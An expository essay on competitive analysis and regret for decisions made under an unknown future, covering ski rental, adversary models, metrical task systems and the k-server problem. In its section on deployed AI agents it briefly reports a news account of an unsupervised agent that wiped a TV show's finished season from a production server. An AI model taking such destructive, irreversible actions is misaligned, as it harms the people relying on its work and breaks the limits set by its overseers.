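# Competitive Analysis and Worst-Case Guarantees for Agents Facing Unknown Futures

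## How to judge decisions made before the future is known

Competitive analysis is a method in computer science for judging a decision-maker that must act before it knows what will happen next. It compares the decision-maker's cost, under the worst possible course of events, with the cost to someone who knew that course in advance. Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan introduced the method systematically in the 1980s, according to *Higher-dimensional Golden Section, Generalized Fibonacci Sequence, and Multiple Online Leasing* (Hu, Luo and Xu, 2026). Early work applied it to choosing which pages of data to keep in a small, fast memory and to reordering a list so that later searches stay short. In such problems, as *Online algorithms* (Albers, 2003) describes them, requests arrive one at a time, and an algorithm must serve them in order, at some cost, without knowing which requests will follow.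 Computer scientists call these online problems, though the name has nothing to do with the internet.

### The ski-rental problem

The standard example is simple enough to solve completely. A skier does not know how many days, D, the season will last until it is over. Renting skis costs 1 a day. Buying a pair costs b, a whole number greater than 1, after which the skier pays nothing more. Each morning that the season continues, a skier who has not yet bought skis must either rent or buy. *Rent, Lease or Buy* (2008) describes this dilemma, whether to commit when the game may end at any moment, as arguably the fundamental problem of the field.

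The ski-rental problem first arose in the design of computers with several processors, and Richard Karp gave it its present name in 1992. *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems* (Karlin, Manasse and colleagues, 1990) treats a typical case, in which a program is waiting for another program to release a lock. The waiting program can keep checking, which uses processor time for as long as it continues, or it can step aside, which adds a fixed overhead for restarting it later. Checking corresponds to renting and stepping aside to buying. *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* (Cardas, Perotin and Simon, 2026) describes the problem more generally as a choice between an irreversible one-time investment and a recurring payment, such as a subscription or a lease.

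With D known from the start, there would be nothing to puzzle over. The skier would rent throughout a season shorter than b days and buy on the first morning of a longer one. The cost of this perfectly informed choice is the offline optimum:

OPT(D) = min(D, b)

The real skier has much less to go on. The only news each morning is that the season has not ended yet, so a rule that leaves nothing to chance (a deterministic rule) comes down to a single number, the day t on which the skier will buy if skiing is still going on. Never buying is the one other possibility. Under the rule "buy on day t", the skier's cost is:

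- D, if the season ends before day t;
- (t − 1) + b, if the season reaches day t.

The competitive ratio of a rule is the smallest number c for which some constant a satisfies

cost ≤ c × OPT + a

on every possible sequence of events. The constant must be the same for all sequences. For a single season a is best set to zero, for a reason that will be easier to see once the bound is in place.

### Why the best deterministic ratio is 2 − 1/b

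Suppose the skier rents for b − 1 days and buys on day b. If the season ends before day b, the skier has only rented and pays D, which is the optimum. If the season reaches day b, the skier pays (b − 1) + b = 2b − 1, while the optimum is b. The ratio is then (2b − 1)/b, or 2 − 1/b, however long the season lasts. With a purchase price of 10, the skier pays at most 19, compared with 10 for a skier who knew the season's length in advance.

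No other deterministic rule has a lower ratio. Suppose the skier plans to buy on day t. No season is worse for this plan than one that ends on day t itself, so that the skier pays full price for skis and uses them once. The cost is t − 1 + b and the optimum is min(t, b). For t up to b, the ratio equals

(t − 1 + b)/t = 1 + (b − 1)/t

which falls as t grows and reaches 2 − 1/b at t = b. For t beyond b, the ratio is (t − 1 + b)/b, which climbs again with every day of delay. A skier who never buys pays D against an optimum of b, and that ratio has no ceiling at all. Day b is therefore the unique best buying day by this yardstick. *Online Algorithms for Multi-shop Ski Rental with Machine Learned Advice* (2020) contains the same derivation for a skier who must also choose among several shops.

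Specialists usually describe this argument as a game against an adversary, an imagined opponent who picks the worst sequence. An adversary who knows the agent's deterministic rule can work out the buying day. Choosing the day at random prevents an oblivious adversary (one that cannot react to the agent's random choices) from predicting it, and lowers the best ratio for large b to about 1.58.

Buying on day b never costs more than b − 1 above the optimum, so if the constant a could be set to b − 1, this rule would count as 1-competitive, as good as perfect foresight. The definition would therefore be meaningless for a single season. It becomes useful when costs accumulate, as they do for a processor that faces the same choice repeatedly. The adversary can then end every season on the day the skier buys, or let it run far past day b if the skier does not buy. Each season costs the skier at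 least 2 − 1/b times that season's optimum. Since the total optimum grows without limit, the gap between the skier's total cost and the optimum eventually exceeds any fixed a.

The bound also depends on the purchase being all or nothing. Hu and colleagues consider two skiers who need two pairs, each at price s, and who can rent for any fraction of a day. If they treat the two pairs as one large purchase, their best ratio is 2. Buying one pair after about 0.618s days and the other after s days lowers the ratio to (5 + √5)/4, or about 1.81. The factor 0.618, the golden section, makes the ratio the same whether the season ends just after the first purchase or just after the second. Buying the first pair earlier would worsen the ratio if the season ended at the first purchase, and buying it later would worsen the ratio if the season ended at the second.

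### Regret and expected cost

Regret measures a difference between costs instead of a ratio. It is the agent's total cost minus that of a comparator on the same sequence of events. By default, the comparator is the best single fixed choice in hindsight. For one ski season, the fixed choices are the possible buying days, and the best of them costs min(D, b). This is also the offline optimum, so regret is the skier's cost minus min(D, b).

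Over many seasons the two benchmarks come apart. Let the skier face T seasons of lengths D₁, D₂ and so on, start each without skis, and choose a buying day tᵢ for season i. The regret is

R(T) = Σ cost(tᵢ, Dᵢ) − min over t of Σ cost(t, Dᵢ)

with both sums running over all T seasons. The comparator knows every season's length but must keep one buying day throughout, whereas the offline optimum adapts to each season separately. If R(T) grows more slowly than T, the regret is sublinear: the average regret per season tends to zero, and in the long run the skier does as well as the best fixed rule.

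Papers measure regret against different comparators, so the comparator needs to be stated. In *Online Algorithms for Repeated Optimal Stopping*, Harada, Kawase and Sumita (2025) measure it against the best online policy for an unknown probability distribution, meaning the best rule for someone who knows the odds but cannot see ahead. They also note that low regret limits only the total loss, while a competitive ratio guarantees a level of performance in a single round. An agent with low regret may therefore still do badly in particular rounds, especially while it is exploring.

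Expected cost dispenses with the adversary and asks for a probability model instead. Let p(d) be the probability that the season lasts exactly d days. Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, write out the expected cost of buying on day t, which comes to

f(t) = Σ p(d) × d + (t − 1 + b) × P(D ≥ t)

where the sum covers the seasons shorter than t days. The first term is the rent in seasons that end before the purchase. The second is the full bill in the rest, weighted by their probability. The best rule by this yardstick is whichever t makes f(t) smallest, and it can fall well before day b or well after it.

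### One example under all the yardsticks

Suppose skis cost 10, and the season lasts 3 days with probability 0.9 and 30 days with probability 0.1. The split into short and long seasons has some basis in practice, since in the multiprocessor programs that Karlin and colleagues discuss, the runs of activity corresponding to seasons were either very short or very long. The results for five rules follow.

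| Rule | Worst ratio | Worst additive gap | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on day 1 | 10 | 9 | 10.0 |
| Buy on day 4 | 3.25 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Buy on day 10 | 1.9 | 9 | 4.6 |
| Buy on day 20 | 2.9 | 19 | 5.6 |
| Never buy | no limit | no limit | 5.7 |

Day 10 is the best day to buy when judged by worst ratio, and day 4 is a poor one, but the order reverses when they are judged by expected cost. Buying on day 4 costs 3 in a short season and 13 in a long one, so the expected cost is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 13 = 4.0. Buying on day 10 costs 3 in a short season and 19 in a long one, so the expected cost is 4.6. Day 4 has the lowest expected cost of any buying day because it comes just after the short seasons have ended, when anyone still skiing can be sure of a long season.

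The worst additive gap is the same for all these rules. If the skier buys on day t, for any t up to 10, and the season ends that day, the skier pays t − 1 + 10 when the optimum is t, a difference of 9. That loss is nine times the optimum for a one-day season but nine tenths of the optimum for a ten-day season, and only the ratio reflects this. Whether this should count is debatable, because the skier loses the same amount of money in both cases.

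Much of the disagreement between the rankings comes from seasons that last exactly four days. Day 4 has its ratio of 3.25 in those seasons, which the probability model rules out. On the two lengths that the model allows, its ratio never exceeds 1.3. Cardas and colleagues count this sort of pessimism among the main issues of competitive analysis, and the complaint seems fair here. But a small error in the model can erase the advantage of day 4. Suppose one season in fifteen lasts four days instead of three. Both rules then cost about 4.67 on average, and any larger share of four-day seasons makes day 10 cheaper.

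Regret becomes relevant when the seasons repeat. Suppose ten seasons match the odds exactly, nine of 3 days and one of 30. A skier who knew each season's length in advance would pay 37 in total. The best fixed rule in hindsight is to buy on day 4, which costs 40. A skier who always buys on day 10 pays 46, which is 6 more than the best fixed rule and 9 more than full foresight. If the same mix continues, this skier's regret grows linearly, by an average of 0.6 a season, even though buying on day 10 is the deterministic rule with the best possible competitive ratio. Harada and colleagues say more generally that a fixed competitive algorithm can be too cautious in repeated settings and can incur regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

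Even a skier who knows the odds perfectly pays 4.0 a season on average, against 3.7 with foresight, and no amount of skill closes that gap. In *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, Cui and Dinitz (2026) give an example where the gap is much wider. Seasons last b/2 or 2b days with equal probability, so the best policy costs b on average, while the hindsight optimum costs only three quarters of b. They conclude that the fair comparison is with the best policy, because any algorithm is itself a policy, and a comparison with hindsight would mix the harm from a bad forecast with the harm from bad luck. However, computing their benchmark requires a probability distribution, whereas min(D, b) can be computed from just the season that took place.

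### What a deployed agent has in common with the skier

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The agent calls a tool, sees the result and chooses the next call before it knows what the rest of the task will require. An agent that is rewriting a program may discover after an hour that a different design would have been better, but changing to it means discarding work. This is a switching cost, the loss from moving from one action or state to another. Part of that loss can't be recovered whatever the agent does next. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which presents a theory of how agents can revise their work partway through, treats the computation and time already spent as sunk costs.

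Other actions are final. *Revisable by Design* classes an action as irreversible when nothing can compensate for its effects or when compensating for them would take a prohibitive amount of resources. This is close to what "irrevocable commitment" means here, a decision the agent cannot later reverse with the resources it has. It is not always clear from the software whether an action can be reversed. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent actions into five classes by how far anyone can recover from them, and gives the example of a public message. The agent can delete the message, but the people who read it may still know what it contained.

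Irreversible actions seem to be rare so far. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate has weaknesses, since the company's own model, Claude, classified the calls and looked at each one in isolation. Even a small share of calls can affect a large share of tasks. If irreversible calls were evenly spaced, four in five runs of a hundred calls would include one, though in practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work.

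The skier is an imperfect model for an agent. The skier knows the price b, is uncertain about only one number, and by following the break-even rule never spends more than b − 1 beyond what perfect foresight would have required. Buying skis is irrevocable, but this limit on the loss makes it a mild commitment. An agent may not know how much damage an action will do, or whether that damage has any limit. Tom's Hardware, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, relayed a report that an agent with access to a production server had wiped a finished season and months of work with it.

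People disagree about how to judge an agent that must act without knowing the future. Its performance could be compared with that of someone who foresaw everything, the best single course it could have kept to throughout, or the best policy available to someone equally ignorant of the future. People also disagree about whether a loss matters more for its size relative to the optimum or for its absolute size. Other open questions are how far to rely on a probability model or forecast whose accuracy nobody can vouch for, and what the agent should fall back on when it fails. It is also disputed whether the agent may stop and ask a supervisor, and if so, how often it can ask before the burden outweighs the benefit. Each of these questions is harder when changing course itself causes a loss, and harder still when one wrong action can permanently rule out good performance.

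## The case for comparing with an optimum that knows the future

Comparing an agent with an optimum that knows the future gives a guarantee that holds on every possible sequence of events and can be proved without a probability model. The comparison can seem unfair, since no real agent has that foresight, but the resulting competitive ratio accounts for how hard each sequence is. The agent may do poorly when even perfect foresight would have done poorly, but it has to do well when the sequence was easy.

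### A guarantee for every sequence

Sleator and Tarjan (1985), in *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules*, applied this approach to a program that keeps items in a list and finds them by scanning from the front. Finding the item in position i takes i steps. After each search, the program may move the item closer to the front to shorten the next search for it, and this move adds nothing to the step count. The move-to-front rule moves the item all the way to the front, while the transpose rule swaps it with the item just ahead of it.

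Most earlier work had compared the average performance of such rules, assuming that each search is an independent draw from fixed probabilities. Under that assumption, transpose takes no longer per search than move-to-front, on average, in the long run. But when Bentley and McGeoch tested the rules on real data, move-to-front did much better. This is probably because real searches tend to return to recently requested items, a pattern that independent draws do not capture.

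Sleator and Tarjan proved that move-to-front, starting from an empty list, does at most twice as much work as any other rule on any sequence, even a rule designed with knowledge of the whole sequence. The factor is 4 if moving items forward also counts as work. Transpose has no such guarantee. If the searches alternate between the last two items of a long list, transpose keeps swapping them, and every search goes through the whole list. Move-to-front soon brings both items to the front, after which each search examines only two items.

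The proof uses a device that reappears in much harder problems. Run move-to-front beside a rival rule on the same searches, and count the pairs of items that the two lists hold in opposite orders, known as inversions. Suppose the program wants an item at position i in the rival's list and position k in its own, and x of the items ahead of it in its own list are behind it in the rival's. Moving the item to the front removes those x inversions and creates k − 1 − x new ones. The cost of the search plus the change in inversions is therefore

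k + (k − 1 − x) − x = 2(k − x) − 1

The k − 1 − x items ahead of it in both lists number at most i − 1, so k − x is at most i, and the sum is at most 2i − 1. This is less than twice the number of steps the rival took. A search can take more steps than that only if it also removes inversions, and the number of inversions starts at zero and can never be negative, so the excess can't accumulate. Computer scientists call the number of inversions, used this way, a potential function.

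Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, describe competitive analysis as a way to avoid having to say which sequences are likely. They add that a good competitive algorithm would also do well under an unknown probability distribution. This follows in two steps. If cost ≤ c × OPT + a on every sequence, then averaging both sides over any distribution gives

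expected cost ≤ c × expected OPT + a

No policy can have a lower cost than OPT on any sequence, so the algorithm's expected cost is at most c times that of the best policy for that distribution, plus the constant a. The designer doesn't need to know the distribution to get this guarantee.

Choosing rules by their worst-case cost alone would also require no probabilities, but it would often lead to bad choices. If skis cost 10, the rule with the lowest worst-case cost is to buy on the first morning, because the skier then never pays more than 10. That is a poor choice if the season lasts one day, and the competitive ratio reflects this because someone with foresight would have paid only 1. In the list problem, every rule has the same worst-case cost per search, since an adversary can always ask for the last item. Sleator and Tarjan's theorem instead yields a measure of how hard each sequence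 is. They score a search as 1 plus the number of items the program has handled since it last handled this one. The total score equals the cost of move-to-front and is within a factor of 2 of the optimum.

Sleator and Tarjan tentatively concluded that, for lists, their measure was both more realistic and more robust than average-case analysis. They were more cautious about paging (choosing what to keep in fast memory), where the ratio grows with the size of the fast memory.

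### What the adversary can see

A deterministic rule is completely predictable, so it makes no difference whether the adversary writes the whole sequence beforehand or makes it up along the way. The difference matters once the agent makes random choices. Ben-David and colleagues distinguish three adversaries. All three know the agent's rule, including its probabilities, but they differ in what they see and in how they must serve their own sequence.

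- An oblivious adversary fixes the entire sequence before the agent makes any choice, and pays the offline optimum for it.
- An adaptive online adversary chooses each event after seeing the agent's earlier choices, but must settle its own response to that event immediately, before the agent responds.
- An adaptive offline adversary also chooses each event after seeing the agent's earlier choices, but waits until the end and then pays the offline optimum for the sequence it has produced.

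Ski rental shows why the difference matters. An adaptive offline adversary can wait for the skier to buy and end the season that day, which is the worst season for the skier. If skis cost 10, the ratio is then at least 1.9 whichever buying day the skier draws, so randomizing doesn't help. An oblivious adversary must choose the length of the season without knowing the outcome of the draw, and any length is bad for some buying days and harmless for others.

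Ben-David and colleagues proved that random choices never help against an adaptive offline adversary, provided the agent has finitely many options at each step. They treat the problem as a game that the adversary wins if the agent's cost exceeds its allowance. An adversary strategy that beat every deterministic rule would also beat every random one, because a random rule is a probability distribution over deterministic rules. So if some random rule stays within the allowance, the adversary has no winning strategy. The agent can then answer each request in a way that still leaves the adversary without a winning strategy, and always choosing such an answer gives a deterministic rule with the same ratio.

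The theorem proves that a deterministic rule exists but does not give a way to find it. Ben-David and colleagues cite Deng and Mahajan's game, in which a computer can carry out a random strategy with a ratio of 1 but no deterministic strategy with a finite ratio. They also show that an adaptive online adversary falls between the other two. If one random rule has ratio c against the adaptive online adversary, and some random rule has ratio d against an oblivious adversary, then a deterministic rule with ratio c × d exists.

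The right adversary model depends on whether the agent's surroundings respond to its actions. The weather does not respond to a skier's purchase, so an oblivious adversary is pessimistic enough. A competitor or attacker who watches what the agent does is closer to an adaptive adversary, and a guarantee proved against an oblivious one may not hold.

### Random buying days and Yao's principle

Against an oblivious adversary, the skier can work out the best random rule exactly. Let p(t) be the probability of planning to buy on day t, for t from 1 to b. Consider what happens to the expected cost when the season lasts D days instead of D − 1. If the planned day is D, the skier now has to pay the purchase price b. If it is later, the skier pays one more day's rent. The expected cost therefore rises by

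b × p(D) + P(planned day is later than D)

The skier can choose the probabilities so that this increase is the same number, c, on each of the first b days. The expected cost is then c × D for a season of up to b days and c × b for any longer one, which is exactly c times the optimum in both cases. Working backwards from day b, each day must be 1 − 1/b times as likely as the day after it. Since the probabilities must sum to 1,

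c = 1 / (1 − (1 − 1/b)^b)

For b = 10, c is about 1.54, and the probabilities rise from about 6% on the first day to about 15% on the tenth. As b grows, (1 − 1/b)^b approaches 1/e, and c approaches e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. Karlin and colleagues obtained this figure for programs waiting for a lock.

The random rule has a lower ratio, but its expected cost is 54% above the optimum in every season, including short ones in which a skier who waits until day 10 to buy matches the optimum. In the earlier example, where 90% of seasons last 3 days and the rest last 30, the random rule's expected cost is about 5.7, compared with 4.6 for always buying on day 10.

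Yao's principle gives a lower bound on the ratio of every random algorithm without the need to check each one. Suppose that, for some probability distribution over sequences, every deterministic algorithm has an expected cost of at least c times the expected optimum. A random algorithm is a mixture of deterministic ones, so the same bound applies to it, and there must be some single sequence on which its expected cost is at least c times the optimum. Once the additive constant is taken into account, no random algorithm can have a ratio below c against an oblivious adversary. *The Randomized k-Server Conjecture Is False!* (Bubeck, Coester and Rabani, 2022) states a stronger form of the principle, that the best lower bound obtainable in this way equals the best ratio a random algorithm can achieve. The paper also notes that the bound compares two expected costs and is not an average of ratios.

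For ski rental, a suitable distribution has the season continue each day with probability 1 − 1/b, however long it has already lasted. With b = 10, the chance of another day is 90%, and the skier learns nothing from renting about how much of the season is left. On any morning of the season, an average of 10 days of skiing remain, so renting until the end costs 10 on average, which is also the price of the skis. Every rule therefore has an expected cost of 10. Someone who knew the length would pay about 6.51 on average. The ratio of these costs is 1.54, which matches the ratio of the random rule above, so the random rule is optimal.

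Competitive analysis uses probability distributions to prove limits on what any agent can achieve, but its guarantee does not depend on any distribution.

### Metrical task systems

Ski rental has one decision and one unknown. In 1987 Allan Borodin, Nathan Linial and Michael Saks introduced a much more general model, the metrical task system. An agent is always in one of n states, and moving from state x to state y costs d(x, y). These costs form a metric, which means that a move costs the same in both directions and that a detour through a third state never saves anything. At each step a task arrives with a list of costs, one for each state. The agent reads the list, decides whether to stay or move, and pays for the task in whichever state it ends up:

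total cost = Σ [d(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) + rₜ(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the agent's state after task t arrives, and rₜ(s) is the cost of doing that task in state s. An infinite cost rules a state out for that task. The states could be ways of arranging data or alternative designs for a program, as long as switching between two states costs the same in both directions. This symmetry excludes irrevocable commitments, but the model still covers a large class of problems with switching costs. Switching costs also make it hard to combine a good competitive ratio with low regret.

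As Bubeck and colleagues recount, the best deterministic ratio is exactly 2n − 1, whatever the distances between the states. To see why no deterministic agent can do better, suppose the adversary always assigns a tiny cost ε to the agent's current state and zero to the others. Now imagine 2n − 1 rivals facing the same tasks, with one in the agent's state and two in each of the other states. When the agent stays put and incurs ε, so does exactly one rival. When the agent moves from x to y, one of the two rivals in y moves to x at the same cost, which again leaves one rival in the agent's state and two in each of the others. The rivals' total cost is therefore about the same as the agent's, apart from an extra ε for each move, which becomes negligible as ε shrinks. So the rival with the lowest cost incurs at most about 1/(2n − 1) of the agent's cost, and the optimum's cost can't be higher than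 that rival's.

With two states the ratio is 3, compared with just under 2 for ski rental. A skier who has bought skis has nothing more to pay that season, but here the adversary can impose new costs in whichever state the agent moves to. With hundreds of states, a ratio of 2n − 1 is a very weak guarantee, and better guarantees require problems with more structure.

### The k-server problem and the work function algorithm

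Mark Manasse, Lyle McGeoch and Sleator introduced such a problem in 1988. In the k-server problem, k servers, which might be repair crews, stand at points in some space. Requests arrive at points one at a time, and a server must go to each request immediately. The cost is the total distance the servers travel. The problem is a metrical task system in which each state is a configuration, meaning a set of positions for all k servers. Two servers on 20 points have 190 configurations, so the general bound gives a ratio of 379. Manasse and colleagues showed that no deterministic algorithm can have a ratio below k when there are more than k points. They conjectured that a ratio of k is always achievable, which would mean a ratio of 2 for two servers.

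The obvious greedy strategy, sending the nearest server, can move servers arbitrarily farther than the optimum does. Suppose two servers stand at 0 and 10 on a line, and the requests are at 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. The server that starts at 0 is always the nearest, so it shuttles between 0 and 4, travelling a distance of 4 for each request. Someone who knew the sequence would move the server at 10 to point 4 on the first request, a distance of 6, and never move a server again. After a hundred requests, the total distance is 400 for the greedy strategy and still 6 for the optimum.

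The work function algorithm avoids this by keeping track of what the best course would have been so far. Its work function, wₜ(X), is the lowest cost at which someone with foresight could have served the first t requests and finished in configuration X. It depends only on past requests, so the algorithm can compute it as it goes:

1. At the start, set w₀(X) to the distance from the starting configuration to X.
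2. When a request arrives at point r, leave the value unchanged for every configuration that already includes r. For any other configuration X, some server must have gone to r and then moved on to its place in X. The new value is the lowest result, over the points x in X, of wₜ₋₁(X with r in place of x) + d(r, x).
3. Among the configurations that include r, move to the one with the lowest sum of wₜ(X) and the distance from the current configuration to X.

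The algorithm would be greedy if it used only the distance term. With only the work function, it would move to whichever configuration looked best in hindsight, however far away it was. Three configurations matter in the example.

| Request | w{0, 4} | w{0, 10} | w{4, 10} | Algorithm moves to | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 0 | 4 | {0, 10} (start) | 0 |
| First, at 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 | {4, 10} | 4 |
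| Second, at 0 | 6 | 8 | 12 | {0, 10} | 4 |
| Third, at 4 | 6 | 12 | 12 | {0, 4} | 6 |

On the first request, sending the near server gives a sum of 4 + 4 = 8 and sending the far server gives 6 + 6 = 12, so the near server moves. On the second, it moves back, since 8 + 4 = 12 is less than the 6 + 10 = 16 for finishing with servers at 0 and 4. By the third request, keeping a server at 10 has required more movement, so sending the near server again gives 12 + 4 = 16, while sending the far one still gives 6 + 6 = 12. The far server moves, which brings the total distance to 14, and neither server has to move again while the pattern continues. As in ski rental, the algorithm repeats a small expense, here a short move, until the total is large enough to justify a bigger one.

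### The proof of the k-server conjecture

The conjecture remained open for 38 years. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou came closest in 1995, when they proved that the work function algorithm has a ratio of at most 2k − 1 on every space. Then, in September 2026, Coester, Koutsoupias and Zbysiński (2026), in *The k-server conjecture is true*, proved that the same algorithm achieves k. Their exact bound is

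cost ≤ k × OPT + cl(C₀)

where cl(C₀) is the sum of the distances between all pairs of servers in the starting configuration. In the example, cl(C₀) is 10, so the bound is 2 × 6 + 10 = 22, and the algorithm paid 14. The additive term matters here, because 14 is more than twice 6. The ratio of 2 becomes informative only when the optimum is large compared with the initial distance between the servers.

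The proof relies on a potential function, as Sleator and Tarjan's did, but a much harder one to find. Each request raises the work function for some configurations. Coester and colleagues start from a known result: the algorithm's total cost, plus the final work function value of the configuration it ends in, is at most the sum of the largest rises at each request. In the example the largest rises are 8, 8, 4 and 4, and then zero. They sum to 24, which is indeed more than 14 + 6. To bound this sum in general, Coester and colleagues need a potential with three properties:

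- It starts at −cl(C₀).
- At each request it increases by at least the largest rise in the work function.
- It never exceeds (k + 1) × wₜ(X) − cl(X) for any configuration X.

Over the whole sequence, the rises then sum to at most (k + 1) × OPT + cl(C₀) − cl(X), where X is the optimum's final configuration. In the example, this bound is 18 + 10 − 4 = 24, which equals their actual sum. Subtracting the final work function value, which is at least OPT, leaves at most k × OPT plus the starting term cl(C₀).

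Coester and colleagues found their potential by turning the work function into algebra. They give each point a column of k expressions in a symbol z, whose exponents record costs. The work function's update rule adds distances and takes the minimum. Multiplying two expressions adds their exponents, and in a sum the lowest exponent normally dominates, so the algebra can reproduce both operations. The k columns belonging to X form a square table, and wₜ(X) is the lowest exponent in its determinant, a single quantity computed from the table. A request replaces one row of the table. The potential comes from a larger table, built from products of pairs of columns, in which the distances between points enter with a negative sign.

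AI systems contributed substantially to the proof. Coester and colleagues first designed a potential for three servers and proved without AI that it worked. Discussions with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped them reformulate it more symmetrically. ChatGPT 6 Astra then derived an algebraic proof for any number of servers. The published proof is adapted from that one. The human authors supplied the column representation, and the model converted the proof.

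Anything written before September 2026 describes the conjecture as open. One example is *k-server-bench* (Brilliantov, Bamas and Abbé, 2026), in which AI agents searched for a potential for four servers on a circle. Their best candidate violated 3 of the about 7 million inequalities it needed to satisfy, while the best human-designed one violated 17.

### The randomised conjecture and its failure

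A similar conjecture for randomized algorithms was false. Since the early 1990s, researchers had expected that random choices would reduce the ratio from k to one proportional to log k on every space, against an oblivious adversary. They had proved this for some spaces, including those where all distances are equal. Coester, who worked on both conjectures, had seen no reason to doubt it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Refute a Widespread Belief About Online Algorithms* (2023). Bubeck and colleagues posted their refutation in late 2022 and presented it at a leading theory conference in 2023. They proved that on some spaces with only k + 1 points, the best ratio is at least proportional to the square of log k.

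Bubeck and colleagues' proof applies Yao's principle. With k servers on k + 1 points, exactly one point has no server, and following this gap is simpler than following the servers. The requests drive the gap from one end of a loop to the other, along either of two equally long routes. Early requests force the agent to commit to a route. Repeated coin tosses then choose between the routes, and a gap on the chosen route has to advance. By chance, one route is chosen less often than the other, by about the square root of the number of tosses. Further requests then force the agent onto that route for the rest of the way. The optimum knows from the start which route this will be, while the agent has to guess. The proof then replaces each link of the loop with a smaller copy of the construction, and the agent's disadvantage grows with every level.

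A ratio is less useful in practice when it is large. A ratio of k still allows ten servers to travel ten times as far as necessary. Small changes to a problem can also make the ratio much worse. Hwang (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Randomized Generalized k-Server on Uniform Metrics*, studies a version in which each server moves in its own space and any one of them can answer a request. When all moves have equal weight, the best ratio a randomized algorithm can achieve grows in proportion to k log k. When some servers' moves have more weight than others', it grows exponentially with k. These limits apply to every algorithm that cannot see the future, so they show how much foresight helps in the problem. They are less useful for choosing between algorithms, because an algorithm with an optimal ratio of a million could still perform very badly on the sequences that matter.

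### Whether a ratio needs a natural zero

A more basic objection is to dividing one cost by another at all. When skis cost 10, the best deterministic ratio is 19/10, which the MIT course notes *Competitive Analysis* also derive. Suppose the skier must also pay 90 for a season pass, whatever else happens. The worst case becomes 109 against an optimum of 100, and the ratio falls to 1.09. The skier behaves as before and wastes the same 9, but now looks nearly optimal.

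The change can also reverse the ranking of two rules. Without the pass, the worst-case ratio is 2.9 for buying on day 20 and 10 for buying on day 1, so day 20 looks much better. With the pass, the ratios are 119/100 = 1.19 for day 20 and 100/91, or about 1.10, for day 1, so day 1 looks better. If the skier instead receives a subsidy of 10 at the start of the season, the optimal cost for a long season is zero and no finite ratio exists.

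A competitive ratio depends on where zero is set. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply competitive analysis to utilities, the numbers decision theory uses to represent how much an agent values different outcomes, because in the standard theory their zero is arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change which gambles the agent prefers, just as moving the zero of a temperature scale doesn't make anything warmer, but it does change the competitive ratio. The problem can arise in the framework of Ben-David and colleagues, which allows any real-valued cost function. Differences between utilities and comparisons of expected utility do not depend on where the zero is.

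The additive constant in the definition helps a little. If the skier buys one pass for life, its cost becomes insignificant over many seasons, and the long-run ratio returns to 1.9. If the skier has to buy a new pass every season, the optimum increases each time, and the ratio stays at 1.09. Bubeck and colleagues note that for some problems researchers usually require the constant to be zero, in which case even a one-time cost affects the ratio.

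The usual reply is that the quantities in these problems do have a natural zero. Money, time, energy and distance can all be zero whatever scale is used, and "twice as much fuel" has a clear meaning. This reply seems right for a processor waiting for a lock or for a fleet of repair vans. It is less convincing for an agent whose costs include a user's annoyance or the loss of someone's trust, which have no agreed unit or zero.

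Even when costs are measured in money, someone has to decide which ones to count. One could leave out any cost that the agent's decisions cannot affect, such as the season pass. But the skier also has to pay at least 1 on the first morning, whether renting or buying. Leaving that out as well raises the ratio from 19/10 = 1.9 to 18/9 = 2. Applied fully, the principle would exclude the whole amount that nobody could have avoided paying on the sequence that occurred. That amount is the offline optimum, so subtracting it makes the denominator zero. All that remains is the difference between what the agent paid and what it needed to pay, which is a form of regret.

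## The case for regret against a fixed comparator

Regret needs no natural zero, because it subtracts one cost from another. But the main argument for regret is that an agent can keep it low. An agent that knows nothing in advance often can't come close to the best choices made with knowledge of the future, but it can match the best single fixed choice in hindsight, on average and on any sequence of events. Much of online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies repeated decisions with feedback, depends on this fact.

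### Why the comparator has to be restricted

In the standard setting, an agent chooses one of N options in each of T rounds and can switch options between rounds without penalty. It learns every option's loss, a number between 0 and 1, only after choosing, whereas in the k-server problem the agent sees each request before it moves.

Blum and Mansour show in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* that an agent cannot guarantee a loss close to that of someone who knows the sequence in advance. Suppose that in each round an adversary gives a loss of 0 to the option the agent is least likely to choose and a loss of 1 to all the others. With N options, the agent picks the zero-loss option with probability at most 1/N, so its expected loss over T rounds is at least T(1 − 1/N). With ten options, that is at least 90% of the maximum possible loss. Someone who knew the sequence would lose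 nothing, and because this offline optimum is zero, no finite competitive ratio exists either.

Blum and Mansour motivate the weaker comparator by imagining a designer who sells a client a sophisticated algorithm. The client later complains that some simple alternative would have incurred far less loss. Regret measures how justified this complaint is. The client may reasonably complain that the designer should have stuck with option 3, but not that the designer should have known the future.

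### Why following the leader fails

The obvious rule of choosing whichever option has the lowest total loss so far can fail to compete with the best fixed option on a short alternating sequence of losses. Suppose there are two options, A and B, and ties go to A.

| Round | Total loss so far (A, B) | Leader | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss from following the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
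| 2 | 0.5, 0 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5, 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5, 1 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5, 2 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The leader changes after every round, and the new leader always incurs the next loss. After ten rounds, following the leader has a total loss of 9.5, while A alone would have lost 4.5 and B alone 5. The regret is 5 and keeps growing by about half a unit per round.

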